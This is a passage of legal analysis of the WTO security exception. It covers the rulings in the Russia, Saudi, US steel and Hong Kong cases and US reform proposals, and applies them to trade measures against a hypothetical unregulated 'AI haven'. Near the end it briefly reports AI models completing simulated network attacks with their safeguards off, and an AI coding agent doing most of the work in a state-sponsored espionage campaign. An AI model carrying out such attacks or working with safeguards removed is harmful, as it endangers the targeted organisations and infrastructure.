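The panel defined an emergency in international relations as a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state" (paragraph 7.76). Political and economic disputes, even urgent or serious ones, qualify only if they also give rise to defence or military interests, or to interests in maintaining law and public order (paragraph 7.75). The panel based this limit on the other subjects in paragraph (b), namely nuclear materials, arms, military supplies and war.

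The definition could still cover many situations. The April 2019 commentary *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* describes heightened tension or general instability as a low standard, and suggests that any of the military operations the United States was then conducting abroad would meet it. According to the commentary, a state would probably have more trouble connecting its trade measure to the emergency, as the United States might with its steel tariffs.

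Russia described its own emergency only indirectly. It asked the panel whether a hypothetical country would face an emergency if a neighbour had unrest near their shared border and lost control of that border, refugees crossed over, and other states imposed sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched the real situation, Russia pointed to a WTO report in which Ukraine had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east.

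The panel accepted that Russia had identified the situation clearly enough (paragraph 7.119). To judge how grave it was, the panel relied largely on two United Nations General Assembly resolutions that Ukraine had submitted. By December 2016, the Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. The panel also relied on other countries' sanctions against Russia (paragraph 7.122). It found that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that Russia had introduced all three restrictions during it (paragraphs 7.123–7.125).

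The panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency (paragraph 7.121). Russia could therefore rely on the emergency even though the General Assembly had condemned its occupation of Crimea.

### What the state decides for itself

A state has much more freedom once a panel has found an emergency. The WTO panel described essential security interests as those relating to the state's basic functions of protecting its territory and population from external threats and maintaining law and order at home (paragraph 7.130). Each state generally defines these interests for itself, because threats differ between countries and change over time (paragraph 7.131).

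The main limit is good faith, a general principle of treaty law. A state may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest to escape its GATT obligations (paragraphs 7.132–7.133). It must also explain its security interests well enough to show they are genuine (paragraph 7.134).

The further an emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of law and order, the more specifically a state must explain the security interests at stake (paragraph 7.135). In a war, the military interests are fairly obvious. The panel thought the situation between Russia and Ukraine was very close to the "hard core" of war, so it accepted Russia's vague references to border security as "minimally satisfactory" (paragraphs 7.136–7.137).

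Good faith also applies to the connection between the measure and the interest. The state need not prove that its measure works, but the measure must not be "implausible" as a way to protect the interest (paragraph 7.138). The panel asked whether Russia's restrictions were so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect its security (paragraph 7.139).

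Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the EU. The panel accepted that they were an immediate response to that agreement, but called this only a partial explanation, since Ukraine's turn towards the EU was connected to the events that led to the emergency (paragraphs 7.141–7.142). The 2014 restrictions stopped traders from evading Russia's food bans, which Russia had adopted in response to foreign sanctions over the emergency (paragraph 7.143). All three restrictions also affected transit from Ukraine at a time when the border was insecure (paragraph 7.144). The panel considered this enough to make the restrictions plausible as security measures.

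The panel left it to Russia to decide whether the restrictions were necessary (paragraph 7.146). It did not weigh their benefits against their harm to trade or look for milder alternatives, as a panel would under the general exceptions. It concluded that the security exception covered all three restrictions (paragraph 7.149).

Unusually, the panel considered the security exception before deciding whether Russia had broken any obligation. It reasoned that an emergency changes the circumstances in which a panel must judge a measure, and that a panel does not need to know how far the measure departs from normal rules if it does not review whether the measure was necessary (paragraph 7.108). In case of an appeal, it added that Ukraine would have made a prima facie case that the restrictions violated freedom of transit if Russia had imposed them in normal times (paragraph 8.2).

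Russia therefore won the case despite losing its argument that the panel could not review its defence. Ukraine did not appeal, and WTO members adopted the report on April 26, 2019. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Russia's economic development ministry welcomed the result, partly because of Russia's dispute with the United States over steel and aluminium tariffs.

### Was the test too lenient?

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen call the panel's assessment of plausibility "circular". The panel was supposed to ask whether the restrictions could plausibly protect Russia's security interests, but much of its reasoning showed only that the restrictions were connected to the emergency. By that reasoning, almost any trade retaliation during a conflict would pass, because the conflict would explain why the state retaliated.

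Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen compared the July 2016 ban with the Eurasian Economic Union's tariff schedule. The ban applied to dutiable goods, so it covered steel pipeline tubes without a heavy concrete shell but not similar tubes with one, which were duty-free. It also covered railway passenger cars with a top speed between 140 and 250 kilometres per hour, but not faster ones, which were duty-free. There is no obvious security reason to ban the slower cars and not the faster ones. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen conclude that Russia chose the goods for economic reasons.

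The restrictions coincided with a steep fall in trade. Ukraine's exports to Kazakhstan fell from about $2.1 billion in 2013 to about $1.07 billion in 2014, and by another 44% in 2016, when Russia imposed the new transit rules. Ukraine's exports to most other markets also fell after 2013, so the restrictions do not explain all of the decline. But unlike exports elsewhere, those to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic did not recover in 2017. The restrictions therefore seem to have been costly to Ukraine, but the trade figures are little evidence of whether Russia had a security reason for them.

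The tariff evidence is much more persuasive. Border security might explain why Russia sent Ukrainian cargo through Belarus, but it does not explain why a product's import duty should determine whether it could cross Russia at all. A panel could have asked Russia to explain this without judging whether the ban was necessary.

Other parts of the criticism are weaker. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, following the legal scholar Lapa, argue that a real security concern would have justified a complete ban on transit from Ukraine, and they treat Russia's partial restrictions as a reason for doubt. But a state may limit a security measure to reduce its cost, and treating restraint as evidence of bad faith would encourage harsher measures. They also suggest that a stricter necessity test might have been appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with the words "which it considers necessary". They acknowledge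 this, and conclude that the ruling fails economic scrutiny but fits the legal design of Article XXI(b).

They also point out that the panel never decided whether a state can protect its security by economically weakening an opponent. If it can, the tariff evidence is much weaker, because a ban on the most valuable exports would serve that purpose whether or not the goods were dangerous. A penalty on an AI haven raises a similar issue because it is partly meant to put economic pressure on the host state.

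### Who had to prove what?

Ukraine complained that the panel had met Russia's burden of proof for it. The United States made a similar criticism, although it had agreed with Russia that the panel should not review the defence at all. The panel replied in its interim review that it could not make a party's case for it but could develop its own legal reasoning. It also relied on facts that were common knowledge.

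This answer is reasonable on whether an emergency existed, since nobody could seriously doubt that Russia and Ukraine were in conflict. It is less satisfactory on the link between the restrictions and Russia's security, because Russia was best placed to explain why it had chosen those goods and routes.

Russia argued that Article XXI(a) excused it from explaining more. The panel did not decide what happens when a state withholds information under paragraph (a) while relying on paragraph (b). Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen discuss two views. Isabelle Van Damme warns that if invoking paragraph (a) were enough to satisfy the burden of proof, the complainant could not properly answer the defence. Michael Hahn suggested in 1991 that a state that refuses to provide information might lose the protection of Article XXI. Hahn's solution would prevent states from winning by withholding information, but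 it could force a government to choose between revealing intelligence and losing its case.

### Did states agree to any review?

The opposite criticism is that the panel should not have reviewed Russia's claim at all. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Calls WTO National Security Ruling ‘Seriously Flawed’* (2019) reports that the Trump administration also called the decision "unpersuasive" when members adopted it. The USTR's *Third Party Oral Statement of the United States* (July 2019), from a dispute over Russian restrictions on European pork, still describes Article XXI as self-judging.

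The best argument for this view is that the three categories are part of the same sentence as "which it considers", and nothing in the text assigns one part to a panel and the other to the state. The panel replied that the categories would be useless if the state judged them itself. That goes slightly too far, because they could still guide a government that wanted to use the exception honestly. But they would not restrain other governments, and preventing abuse was one of the drafters' stated aims. The panel's reading gives the categories a function and still leaves the most sensitive judgement, whether the action is necessary, to the state.

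Another objection is that, in practice, a panel of trade experts is badly placed to resolve a conflict between hostile governments. According to Baschuk (2019), Roberto Azevêdo, then the WTO's Director-General, thought governments should deal with such disputes politically. That may be good advice about whether to bring a case, but it does not settle what Article XXI means once a government has brought one.

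### How much authority the ruling has

An adopted panel report binds only the parties, and only in that dispute. In *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages II* (1996), the Appellate Body held that adopted reports still create legitimate expectations among WTO members, so later panels should take them into account where relevant. But a panel may depart from a report if it finds the reasoning unconvincing. The United States gives such reports even less weight, maintaining in the US Mission Geneva's *Statements by the United States at the WTO General Council Meeting* (2019) that WTO dispute settlement does not create precedent.

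Ukraine did not appeal the panel's report, although the Appellate Body was still hearing appeals in April 2019. Panels ordinarily follow the Appellate Body's interpretations more closely than those of other panels, but the Appellate Body has never ruled on Article XXI. Later panels were therefore free to interpret the exception for themselves.

The ruling also offers less guidance on emergencies that involve no fighting. The panel said that in such emergencies a state must explain its security interests more specifically, but it did not have to decide how much more, because Russia's case was so close to war. A later panel could accept this general approach and still demand much better evidence that the measure protects the state's security.

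## Do later rulings and governments accept that reading of the security exception?

Between 2020 and 2022, WTO panels issued six more reports on the security exception. The panels reviewed the defence in all six cases instead of only recording it, and found no emergency in five. But the defending government appealed each report to the non-functioning Appellate Body, so none became binding. None concerned the GATS version of the exception, which the market state would have to rely on for Measures A and C.

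| Dispute | Emergency claimed | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (June 2020) | The break in relations with Qatar | Emergency found; one measure excused and one not |
| *US – Steel and Aluminium Products* (four reports, December 9, 2022) | A worldwide glut of steel | No emergency |
| *US – Origin Marking* (December 21, 2022) | China's curbs on freedom and autonomy in Hong Kong | No emergency |

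### Saudi Arabia and the pirated broadcasts

Saudi Arabia cut its diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar on June 5, 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. A Qatari company, beIN, held exclusive rights to broadcast major sports events in Saudi Arabia. From August 2017, a pirate service called beoutQ retransmitted beIN's broadcasts seconds after they aired. Saudi "anti-sympathy measures," which discouraged dealings with Qataris, kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to sue, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ. Qatar complained under the WTO's intellectual property agreement (TRIPS), whose Article 73 contains the same security exception.

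The WTO panel in *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* first found that both the obstruction of lawyers and the failure to prosecute broke the agreement. It then applied the 2019 test. Both governments accepted that a panel could decide objectively whether there was an emergency. The panel found that there was one, mainly because a complete break in relations is exceptional. Governments sometimes keep diplomatic ties even while fighting each other. The panel took no position on whether the accusations against Qatar were true.

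Qatar and Japan warned that this reasoning could become circular. A state might break off trade, cite the break as proof of an emergency, and use the emergency to excuse the break. The panel did not have to resolve this problem, because Qatar challenged the treatment of beIN, not the break itself.

Saudi Arabia said it was protecting itself from terrorism and extremism, and the panel accepted this as a sufficient statement of its security interests. The panel also accepted that obstructing lawyers was a plausible security measure, since Saudi Arabia was trying to end all contact with Qataris and had already expelled them and banned them from entering. But prosecuting beoutQ would not have required anyone in Saudi Arabia to deal with a Qatari. The piracy also harmed rights holders elsewhere, such as UEFA and the Premier League, and Brazil told the panel that it could not see how tolerating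 a pirate protected any country's security. The panel concluded that the failure to prosecute was too remote from the emergency to be a plausible security measure.

This was the first measure to fail the plausibility test, so the test has some force, but it is still easy to pass. The panel asked whether keeping lawyers away from beIN fitted the policy of cutting off contact with Qatar, not whether cutting off contact would reduce terrorism. A government with a broad enough policy could connect many measures to it.

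Saudi Arabia appealed the panel report in July 2020, according to antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020). The two governments restored relations in 2021 and agreed in 2022 to end the dispute.

### The American steel tariffs

In 2018, the Trump administration imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under Section 232 of a 1962 law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. It exempted a few countries, including Australia and South Korea, and for a time charged 50% on Turkish steel. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each pursued a WTO complaint through to a ruling. India also complained but settled, so the WTO report on its case contains no findings on the security exception.

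The United States mainly argued that panels could not review the tariffs. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) explains that when the United States had to name an emergency, it pointed to the crisis caused by excess steel capacity. The panels reasoned that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in how gravely it affects international relations. The American evidence fell well short of that standard. It included a June 2018 communiqué in which G7 leaders stressed the urgent need to avoid excess capacity, and an OECD statement that called the problem a serious concern and promised more cooperation.

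The WTO (2022) report on China's complaint concludes that the tariffs exceeded American tariff commitments and broke the most-favoured-nation rule, and that the security exception did not justify them. *Some Questions* asks how the panel would have ruled if the United States had named a different emergency. The answer is unclear because the United States focused mainly on opposing review. A government that argued its security case in full might do better.

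The United States appealed and said it would not remove the duties. As of March 2024, WTO members had not adopted the report on China's complaint in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* (Kobayashi 2024).

### The Hong Kong labels

In July 2020, President Trump determined that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to justify separate treatment under certain American laws. The United States then required goods made in Hong Kong to carry the label "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained that the United States did not treat other members' goods this way. The United States replied that China had eroded freedom and democracy in Hong Kong, most notably through the national security law of 2020.

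The WTO panel in *US – Origin Marking* agreed with the 2019 panel that a state does not judge for itself whether one of the three categories applies. But it defined an emergency differently, as a state of affairs "of the utmost gravity" that amounts to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. It relied partly on the French and Spanish texts of Article XXI, which are as authoritative as the English and refer to "grave" international tension. The United States took these words to mean only "serious tension", which is a fair translation, but the panel read them together with the English word "emergency", which suggests something worse.

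This definition is broader than the 2019 one in one respect. The panel expected most emergencies to involve military or defence interests, but it declined to require this. The emergency also need not arise in the defending state's own territory or in its relations with the complainant.

In practice, however, the new definition is probably harder to satisfy. The 2019 panel's definition included "heightened tension", but the 2022 panel said that most tensions between countries, even quite serious ones, would not qualify. The 2022 panel also looked only at how far relations had deteriorated, whatever the cause. Under this test, a danger therefore counts only to the extent that it worsens relations between states.

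The panel accepted that the United States and others were highly concerned. Several governments had restricted exports of sensitive technology to Hong Kong, suspended extradition treaties or made it easier for residents to emigrate. But American agreements with Hong Kong on tax, parcel delivery and air services remained in force, and most trade continued as before. The United States charged the same tariffs on Hong Kong goods after changing their labels, and Congress had expressly excluded import restrictions from its Hong Kong sanctions law. The panel contrasted these continuing ties with the armed conflict in Ukraine and the complete break between Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

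The panel's reasoning has the awkward consequence that a government weakens its own claim of an emergency if it responds to a threat with a few narrow measures and otherwise keeps trading. The panel could answer that such a government has less need of an exception meant for times when states cannot be expected to follow normal trade rules. Even so, the European Union, which had no stake in the labels, told the panel that there were significant signs of an emergency.

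The United States appealed this report too. Semafor's *The US can't say Hong Kong products are 'made in China'* quotes a spokesperson for the US Trade Representative, who said the government would keep the labels and "not cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters to the WTO".

### Since 2022

No panel appears to have decided since 2022 whether the security exception excuses a measure. In the clean-energy case, the United States relied on the public morals exception instead.

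A later ruling, the WTO's *China* (2023), concerned the steel tariffs indirectly. China had retaliated against the tariffs, arguing that they were really safeguards, which are temporary import restrictions that can give affected exporters a right to retaliate. The panel ruled against China in August 2023, and USTR (2023) welcomed the report for recognising the tariffs as security measures. The 2022 report on China's own complaint had likewise found that the safeguards rules did not apply because the United States had imposed the tariffs under the security exception, even though the exception did not justify them. A government may therefore benefit from invoking security even if its defence later fails, because its trading partners lose a quick way to retaliate.

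The dispute closest to AI has not reached a ruling. On December 12, 2022, China requested consultations with the United States over export controls on advanced computing chips, supercomputer items and semiconductor manufacturing equipment (Kanth, 2022, *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*). Taiwan asked to join the consultations, citing its 26% share of global semiconductor revenue. In its reply, published by USTR, the United States reserved its position that WTO dispute settlement cannot review national security issues. China does not appear to have asked for a panel since. It would have had little to gain from a panel report, because the United States could have blocked its adoption by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which lacks the members to hear appeals.

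### The American case for self-judgment

The American argument starts from the placement of the three categories in the same sentence as "which it considers". USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, from Norway's steel case, adds that the words "taken in time of war or other emergency" describe the state's action, not its security interests. The United States told the Hong Kong panel that no "and" or "or" connects the three categories, so each must be read as part of the main text. It added that whether a situation is serious and demands action is "inherently subjective".

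The Hong Kong panel replied that relations between states can be placed on a scale from friendly to broken, just as temperature can be measured even though people disagree about whether it is warm. This answer is reasonable for the extremes, but the scale has no agreed thresholds, so a panel must still decide where "near-breakdown" begins.

A second argument is about institutions. The United States' *Notification of Appeal* (2023) calls national security issues "political matters not susceptible to review". Its March 2026 paper, *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, adds that litigating them damages the WTO as a place to negotiate and is futile, because no government would or should withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security.

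As it predicted, the United States has so far kept both the steel tariffs and the Hong Kong labels despite the rulings. But a government's refusal to comply does not show what it agreed to. Governments also defy rulings on subsidies and food safety, and nobody infers that panels have no authority to review those subjects.

Supporters of self-judgment also cite a 1949 decision in which GATT members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export controls. Norway (2019) disputed that this decision supports the American reading. The members voted on whether the United States had broken its obligations, and they would have had little reason to do so if invoking security had already settled the matter.

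### What would remain of the obligations?

The main objection to the American reading, which the 2019 panel raised, is that a state could escape its obligations merely by making a declaration. In the invented case, the market state could call Measures A, B and C, or even a ban on the wooden chair, necessary for its security, and a panel would have to record the claim and end its review.

The United States answered part of this objection in the Hong Kong case by noting that for 70 years governments had pursued many trade complaints without invoking security in every dispute, which suggests that self-restraint works. That argument was stronger before 2018, when the United States imposed steel tariffs on close allies and cited oversupply as the emergency. Restraint also depends on each government expecting it from the others, and countries that want to keep out American goods can invoke the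 same exception.

Few governments in these cases have argued that the state invoking the exception alone decides whether it applies. In the Saudi dispute, Bahrain and the United States made that argument, while Australia, Brazil, the EU, Russia and Ukraine accepted that the state's discretion has limits. The United Arab Emirates took a middle position, warning the panel not to apply the plausibility test "too mechanically". Russia had denied in its own 2019 case that a panel could review its defence, but in the Hong Kong dispute it largely endorsed the definition of an emergency from that case.

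### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 proposal

After losing the steel cases, the United States also said it would seek an "authoritative interpretation" of Article XXI from WTO members, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. Members can adopt one by a three-quarters majority, now 125 of 166, and it would guide every later panel. But they almost always act by consensus and have never adopted one.

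The Biden administration's version, set out in December 2024, left the judgement about security to each state but pointed harmed countries to non-violation complaints for redress, according to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*. USTR had already recommended this route to the Hong Kong panel in its *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2022). This route resembles the "redress of some kind" that the American delegate mentioned in 1947.

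The March 2026 paper proposes that members declare that each state determines for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances is present. If a state invoked the exception, an adjudicator "would not review that invocation" and would only note it in the report. The interpretation would cover the GATT, the GATS and the TRIPS Agreement, so it would apply to bans on AI services as well as goods.

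This version does not mention non-violation complaints. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals* asks whether the Trump administration still regards them as the proper remedy, and whether the Biden administration's proposed guidelines for them are still on offer. The omission may mean little, since the treaties give states the right to bring these complaints. But the proposed rule applies to "any dispute" in which a state invokes the exception, so a state could try to invoke it against a non-violation complaint too. If that worked, the host state would have no remedy, whereas under the 2024 version it might have won compensation.

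Opponents could also object on procedural grounds, because the WTO's founding agreement forbids members to use interpretations to get around the rules for amending the treaties. The United States would say that it is restoring the original meaning of Article XXI. Opponents could point out that every panel to consider the question has found that it has some power of review, so removing that power would be an amendment.

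### How other members responded

The American paper itself suggests that the proposal has limited support. It quotes the EU or the United Kingdom to back its positions on transparency, developing-country status, agreements among smaller groups and the most-favoured-nation rule. On security, it says many members have held similar views in the past but names none.

In a General Council discussion of WTO reform, Brazil appears to have argued that major economies' use of the security exception disrupts trade far more than special treatment for developing countries does, according to participants cited by the Third World Network. Hong Kong and China had objected to the American legal position earlier, at a meeting in September 2024. Hong Kong cited the panel rulings against self-judgment, and China said that a restored appeals court was the place to correct a panel's errors (Trade Law Daily's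 *WTO Establishes Dispute Panel in China-US IRA Dispute* (2024)).

The United States published its proposal on March 23, 2026, shortly before the ministerial conference in Yaoundé. Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American-Led WTO Reform Post-MC14* (2026) lists an end to judicial review of security measures among the main American aims there. The conference closed on March 30 without adopting the interpretation. In May, the American ambassador told the General Council of the United States' disappointment that members "could not deliver on key outcomes" (Barloon (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting*). The proposal could still return, since the United States also meant it to shape discussions after the conference.

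### Security clauses in other trade agreements

The March 2026 paper argues that many bilateral and regional agreements leave security judgements to governments, as the United States believes the WTO agreements do. For example, Article 32.2 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, allows a party to apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The article does not limit these measures to listed categories, so a party need not show that there is an emergency.

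The USMCA's wording is at least as useful to the other side. If the GATT already let each state judge everything, the USMCA's negotiators would have had no need to remove the categories. The difference suggests that governments know how to write a broader exception when they want one. Canada seems to treat the two texts differently, since it accepted the USMCA clause but in the Hong Kong dispute largely supported the 2019 panel's definition of an emergency.

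The 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru is even more explicit. A footnote provides that if a party invokes the security exception, the panel "shall find that the exception applies". Article XXI contains no such instruction. The United States can reply that the footnote begins with "for greater certainty", a phrase negotiators use to confirm what they think a text already means. But that would show only what the two countries thought. Under the general law of treaties, later practice helps determine a treaty's meaning if it establishes that all the treaty's parties agree on that meaning, and most WTO members have never accepted a clause like this one.

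Some governments have extended the list of categories instead of dropping it. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 2020 agreement among 15 Asia-Pacific countries including China and Japan, adds categories for action to protect critical public infrastructure, such as communications and power networks, and for action taken in a national emergency. A state worried about attacks on its power grid could rely on that wording without showing that its relations with another country had broken down. The GATT and the GATS have no equivalent category, so under WTO law the state would have to fit its measure into one of the older categories.

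## Would an AI haven meet the conditions of the security exception?

Measures A and C restrict services, so the market state would have to defend them under Article XIV *bis* of the GATS. Article XXI of the GATT would apply to Measure B. Both articles let a state take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only on one of three grounds. The two treaties word the military and nuclear grounds differently.

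| Ground | Goods (GATT Article XXI) | Services (GATS Article XIV *bis*) |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Trade in arms, ammunition and implements of war, and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment | Services that directly or indirectly provision a military establishment |
| Nuclear | Fissionable materials and the materials from which they come | Fissionable and fusionable materials and the materials from which they come |
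| Emergency | War or other emergency in international relations | The same words |

One ground is enough, but the market state would have to prove it. In the dispute over Hong Kong labels, the panel concluded that the United States "has not demonstrated" an emergency (WTO, 2022).

Unlike Article XXI, the services exception in the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* requires a state that relies on the military, nuclear or emergency ground to inform the Council for Trade in Services "to the fullest extent possible" of its measures and of their termination. The market state could leave out intelligence material, because the services exception has the same clause on withholding information as Article XXI(a).

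The treaty does not expressly make this notice a condition of the defence. Ukraine raised a similar issue over Russia's transit restrictions, objecting that Russia had not notified them under a 1982 GATT decision, but the panel upheld Russia's defence. Even so, a government that first mentioned security after the host state complained would invite suspicion about its motives.

### Has any panel applied the services exception?

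No panel appears to have ruled on Article XIV *bis*. The military and nuclear grounds are untested even for goods. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* finds that members have used Article XXI only to justify measures as necessary in an emergency.

A dispute over Chinese apps nearly became a test case for the security exception. In October 2020, China complained at the WTO that American restrictions on its apps broke the GATS and that the United States had not notified the WTO of them. The United States answered that a thorough review had found specific national security risks. *App Bans and International Trade Obligations* (2020) notes that the United States did not cite the exception.

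China also objected to India's ban on Chinese apps, and India made no formal reply. Regulating for Globalization's *Is India's Ban on TikTok and Other Apps Justified by the WTO* (2020) argues that the exception covers the ban, partly because Chinese law requires organisations to assist the security authorities. That requirement explains India's security interest but does not establish an emergency. India could have cited the deadly border battle between its soldiers and China's two weeks before the ban as an emergency. Few market states could cite anything comparable against an AI haven.

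The emergency ground has the same wording in both treaties, so a panel would probably start from the rulings on goods. Hrynkiv and Delimatsis (2020), in *Security exceptions under the GATS*, similarly conclude that Article XIV *bis* gives states broad discretion but limits when they can invoke the exception. They recommend that members agree on a definition of "essential security interests" and a procedure for security measures, which would help both sides in the hypothetical case.

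### Is civilian AI a military supply?

A state might invoke the military ground because armies and businesses can use the same general-purpose models. That ground covers only actions "relating to" services that provision a military establishment, and a panel can check for itself whether an action meets this requirement. The WTO panel in Russia's case noted that the Appellate Body had read "relating to", in the natural resources exception, as requiring a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means".

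Measure A would probably fail that check. The host-state firm sells to ordinary businesses, and drafting their contracts or managing their warehouses does not provision an army. If the firm also serves the host state's army, the market state could argue that civilian subscriptions indirectly support the military by paying for the model. But the treaty also requires the supply to be "for the purpose of" provisioning a military establishment, and a law firm's subscription has no such purpose. A looser reading would let a state ban everything sold by any company with a defence contract.

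The argument is stronger if the host state makes AI firms share customers' data with its armed forces. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* describes China's "military-civil fusion" policy as promoting, if not requiring, data-sharing between companies and the government. Under such a policy, queries from the market state's businesses might help train a military system. But an AI haven attracts developers by leaving them alone, so it is unlikely to impose such a duty.

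The market state could use the military ground for a narrower measure, such as barring the host state's AI from services that its own armed forces use. The treaty refers to "a military establishment" without specifying whose. The version for goods would cover robots for an army depot, but not robots for a supermarket warehouse. That version also covers "implements of war", which might include an armed drone that runs the host state's software. The services version has no such term, so a service that helps criminals write cyberweapons would not qualify unless it also provisioned a military establishment.

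### Why the nuclear ground does not cover chips or models

Proposals to limit AI by controlling chip sales resemble controls on uranium, and some governments may think advanced AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. These parallels might be a reason to negotiate a new exception, but they do not bring AI under the existing one.

The Appellate Body extended China's promise on sound recordings to online music because the promise used generic words. "Fissionable," by contrast, is a technical term for materials whose atomic nuclei can split, and "fusionable" refers to materials whose nuclei can join. Neither term describes a computer chip, and an AI model is not a material.

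A model that explained how to enrich uranium would have some connection with fissionable materials, so a rule against supplying that help might qualify for the exception. But Measure A bans every use of the model, and almost none of those uses relate to nuclear materials.

### Can another state's AI policy cause an emergency?

The market state would therefore need the emergency ground. In *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, Shang and Du argue that this ground can justify sanctions over another state's AI policies if the situation is serious enough. They divide the 2019 panel's definition into two questions: whether there is conflict, tension or crisis, and whether it gives rise to defence or military interests or to interests in maintaining law and public order.

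Shang and Du list four kinds of evidence that a panel may consider:

- relations have deteriorated so far that they concern the international community;
- the situation is publicly known or internationally recognised;
- it has continued for some time;
- other countries have imposed sanctions because of it.

They think the exception's requirements, apart from good faith, are mostly left to the state's own judgement and are not difficult to meet.

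They are right that an emergency need not involve armed conflict, but a later ruling weakened their main example. In 2021 they thought the crisis in Hong Kong was probably serious enough to justify limits on exports of surveillance technology. In 2022 the panel on Hong Kong labels found that the situation had not "escalated to a threshold of requisite gravity", in a passage that the South China Morning Post quotes. The panel's report is not binding, but it is the only ruling on whether that crisis was an emergency.

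Shang and Du also make the 2019 test look easier to meet than it was. They present five facts about Russia's conflict with Ukraine as evidence that the panel considered sufficient for an emergency. The panel called those facts sufficient to identify which situation Russia meant, then used other evidence to decide that the situation was an emergency.

Their account of public order is also too broad. The exception requires an emergency in international relations, but they cite GATS case law in which the term "public order" has covered the prevention of gambling. Compulsive gambling can threaten public order at home without affecting relations with any other country.

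Other scholars are more sceptical. In *Public Policy Defences in the Name of Security*, Bao (2026) finds that most attempts to bring newer security concerns under national security exceptions have failed. *The Trade – (Cyber)security Dilemma* argues that a large majority of cybersecurity measures fall outside the circumstances listed in Article XIV *bis*. It warns that panels would have to balance trade against security amid political and technological uncertainty, and recommends diplomacy and regulatory cooperation instead.

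### Treaty refusals, standing risks and timing

A refusal to join an AI agreement is normally a political disagreement, which the 2019 panel did not count as an emergency unless it gives rise to military or public-order interests. States often refuse treaties, and if refusal alone were enough, a group of countries could create an emergency by drafting an agreement it knew a rival would reject.

The market state would answer that it fears the unsupervised model, whatever the host state has signed. That fear may be reasonable, but a serious risk is not necessarily an emergency. The 2019 panel quoted a dictionary definition of an emergency as a situation "that arises unexpectedly and requires urgent action". A country that has never regulated AI developers presents a standing risk, and other governments have known about it all along. The GATS also requires members to report the end of a security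 measure, which suggests that such measures are meant to end.

An emergency can last for years. The one between Russia and Ukraine began in 2014 and was still going on when Russia imposed its restrictions in 2016. But it began with identifiable events, whereas AI models may improve so gradually that an emergency has no obvious starting point. *If I Were an Appellate Body* (2023) observes that the Hong Kong panel tied the exception to a specific point in time by requiring evidence of a "breakdown" in relations, but did not explain how long a breakdown can last.

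A state must also take its measure during the emergency, as Russia did. This requirement is awkward for the stronger version of the certification plan, under which a state must ban trade with uncertified countries before it can obtain its own certificate. If the market state adopted Measure A three years before an emergency arose, the host state could argue that the measure came too early.

The market state could adopt the ban again once the emergency began. It could also pass a law in advance that took effect only when the government declared an emergency, then argue that it "took" the measure on that date. But a dormant ban would probably not work for the certification plan, which depends on penalties that apply by default.

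### If the host state only has lax rules

In the hypothetical case, the host state has lax rules, but nobody has traced any harm to its model. The security defence would almost certainly fail because there is no armed conflict, acute tension or general instability.

If every certified country banned the host state's AI, the market state could cite those bans as evidence of an emergency, much as the 2019 panel cited sanctions against Russia. But countries imposed those sanctions in response to the annexation of territory and fighting. Bans imposed only because of a missing certificate show that many governments disapprove of the host state's policy. If a panel accepted such bans as proof of an emergency, governments could create the emergency by imposing them.

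Even if a panel found an emergency, the market state would have to describe its security interests in more detail than Russia did, because the situation is so far from war. A general statement that AI is dangerous would surely not be enough. The market state would need to identify who might attack it, what they might attack and how the host state's model would help them.

The general exceptions are the better defence on these facts, and the market state could raise its security concerns under them too. Bao finds that WTO adjudicators in energy disputes gave such concerns substantial weight under those exceptions, and were more permissive when the concerns were closer to traditional defence. A fear that AI will help a hostile state disable the power grid is fairly close to traditional defence. The market state would still have to show that the ban was necessary and not arbitrary.

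### If attackers repeatedly use the host state's models

Suppose instead that attackers use the firm's model several times to disable hospitals and parts of the power grid in the market state. The firm leaves their accounts open, and the host state refuses to investigate.

The market state could point to evidence from 2026 that AI increases this danger. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack on a company. Over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model had yet finished it, but by July the strongest models, with their safeguards off, could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. The host state could answer that the real campaigns the paper describes exploited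 familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default credentials.

This evidence concerns the danger from AI in general, so the market state would still need to show an emergency between states. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows why this could be difficult. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic's coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The model was American, but any emergency the campaign caused would most naturally have been between China and the countries whose organisations were targeted.

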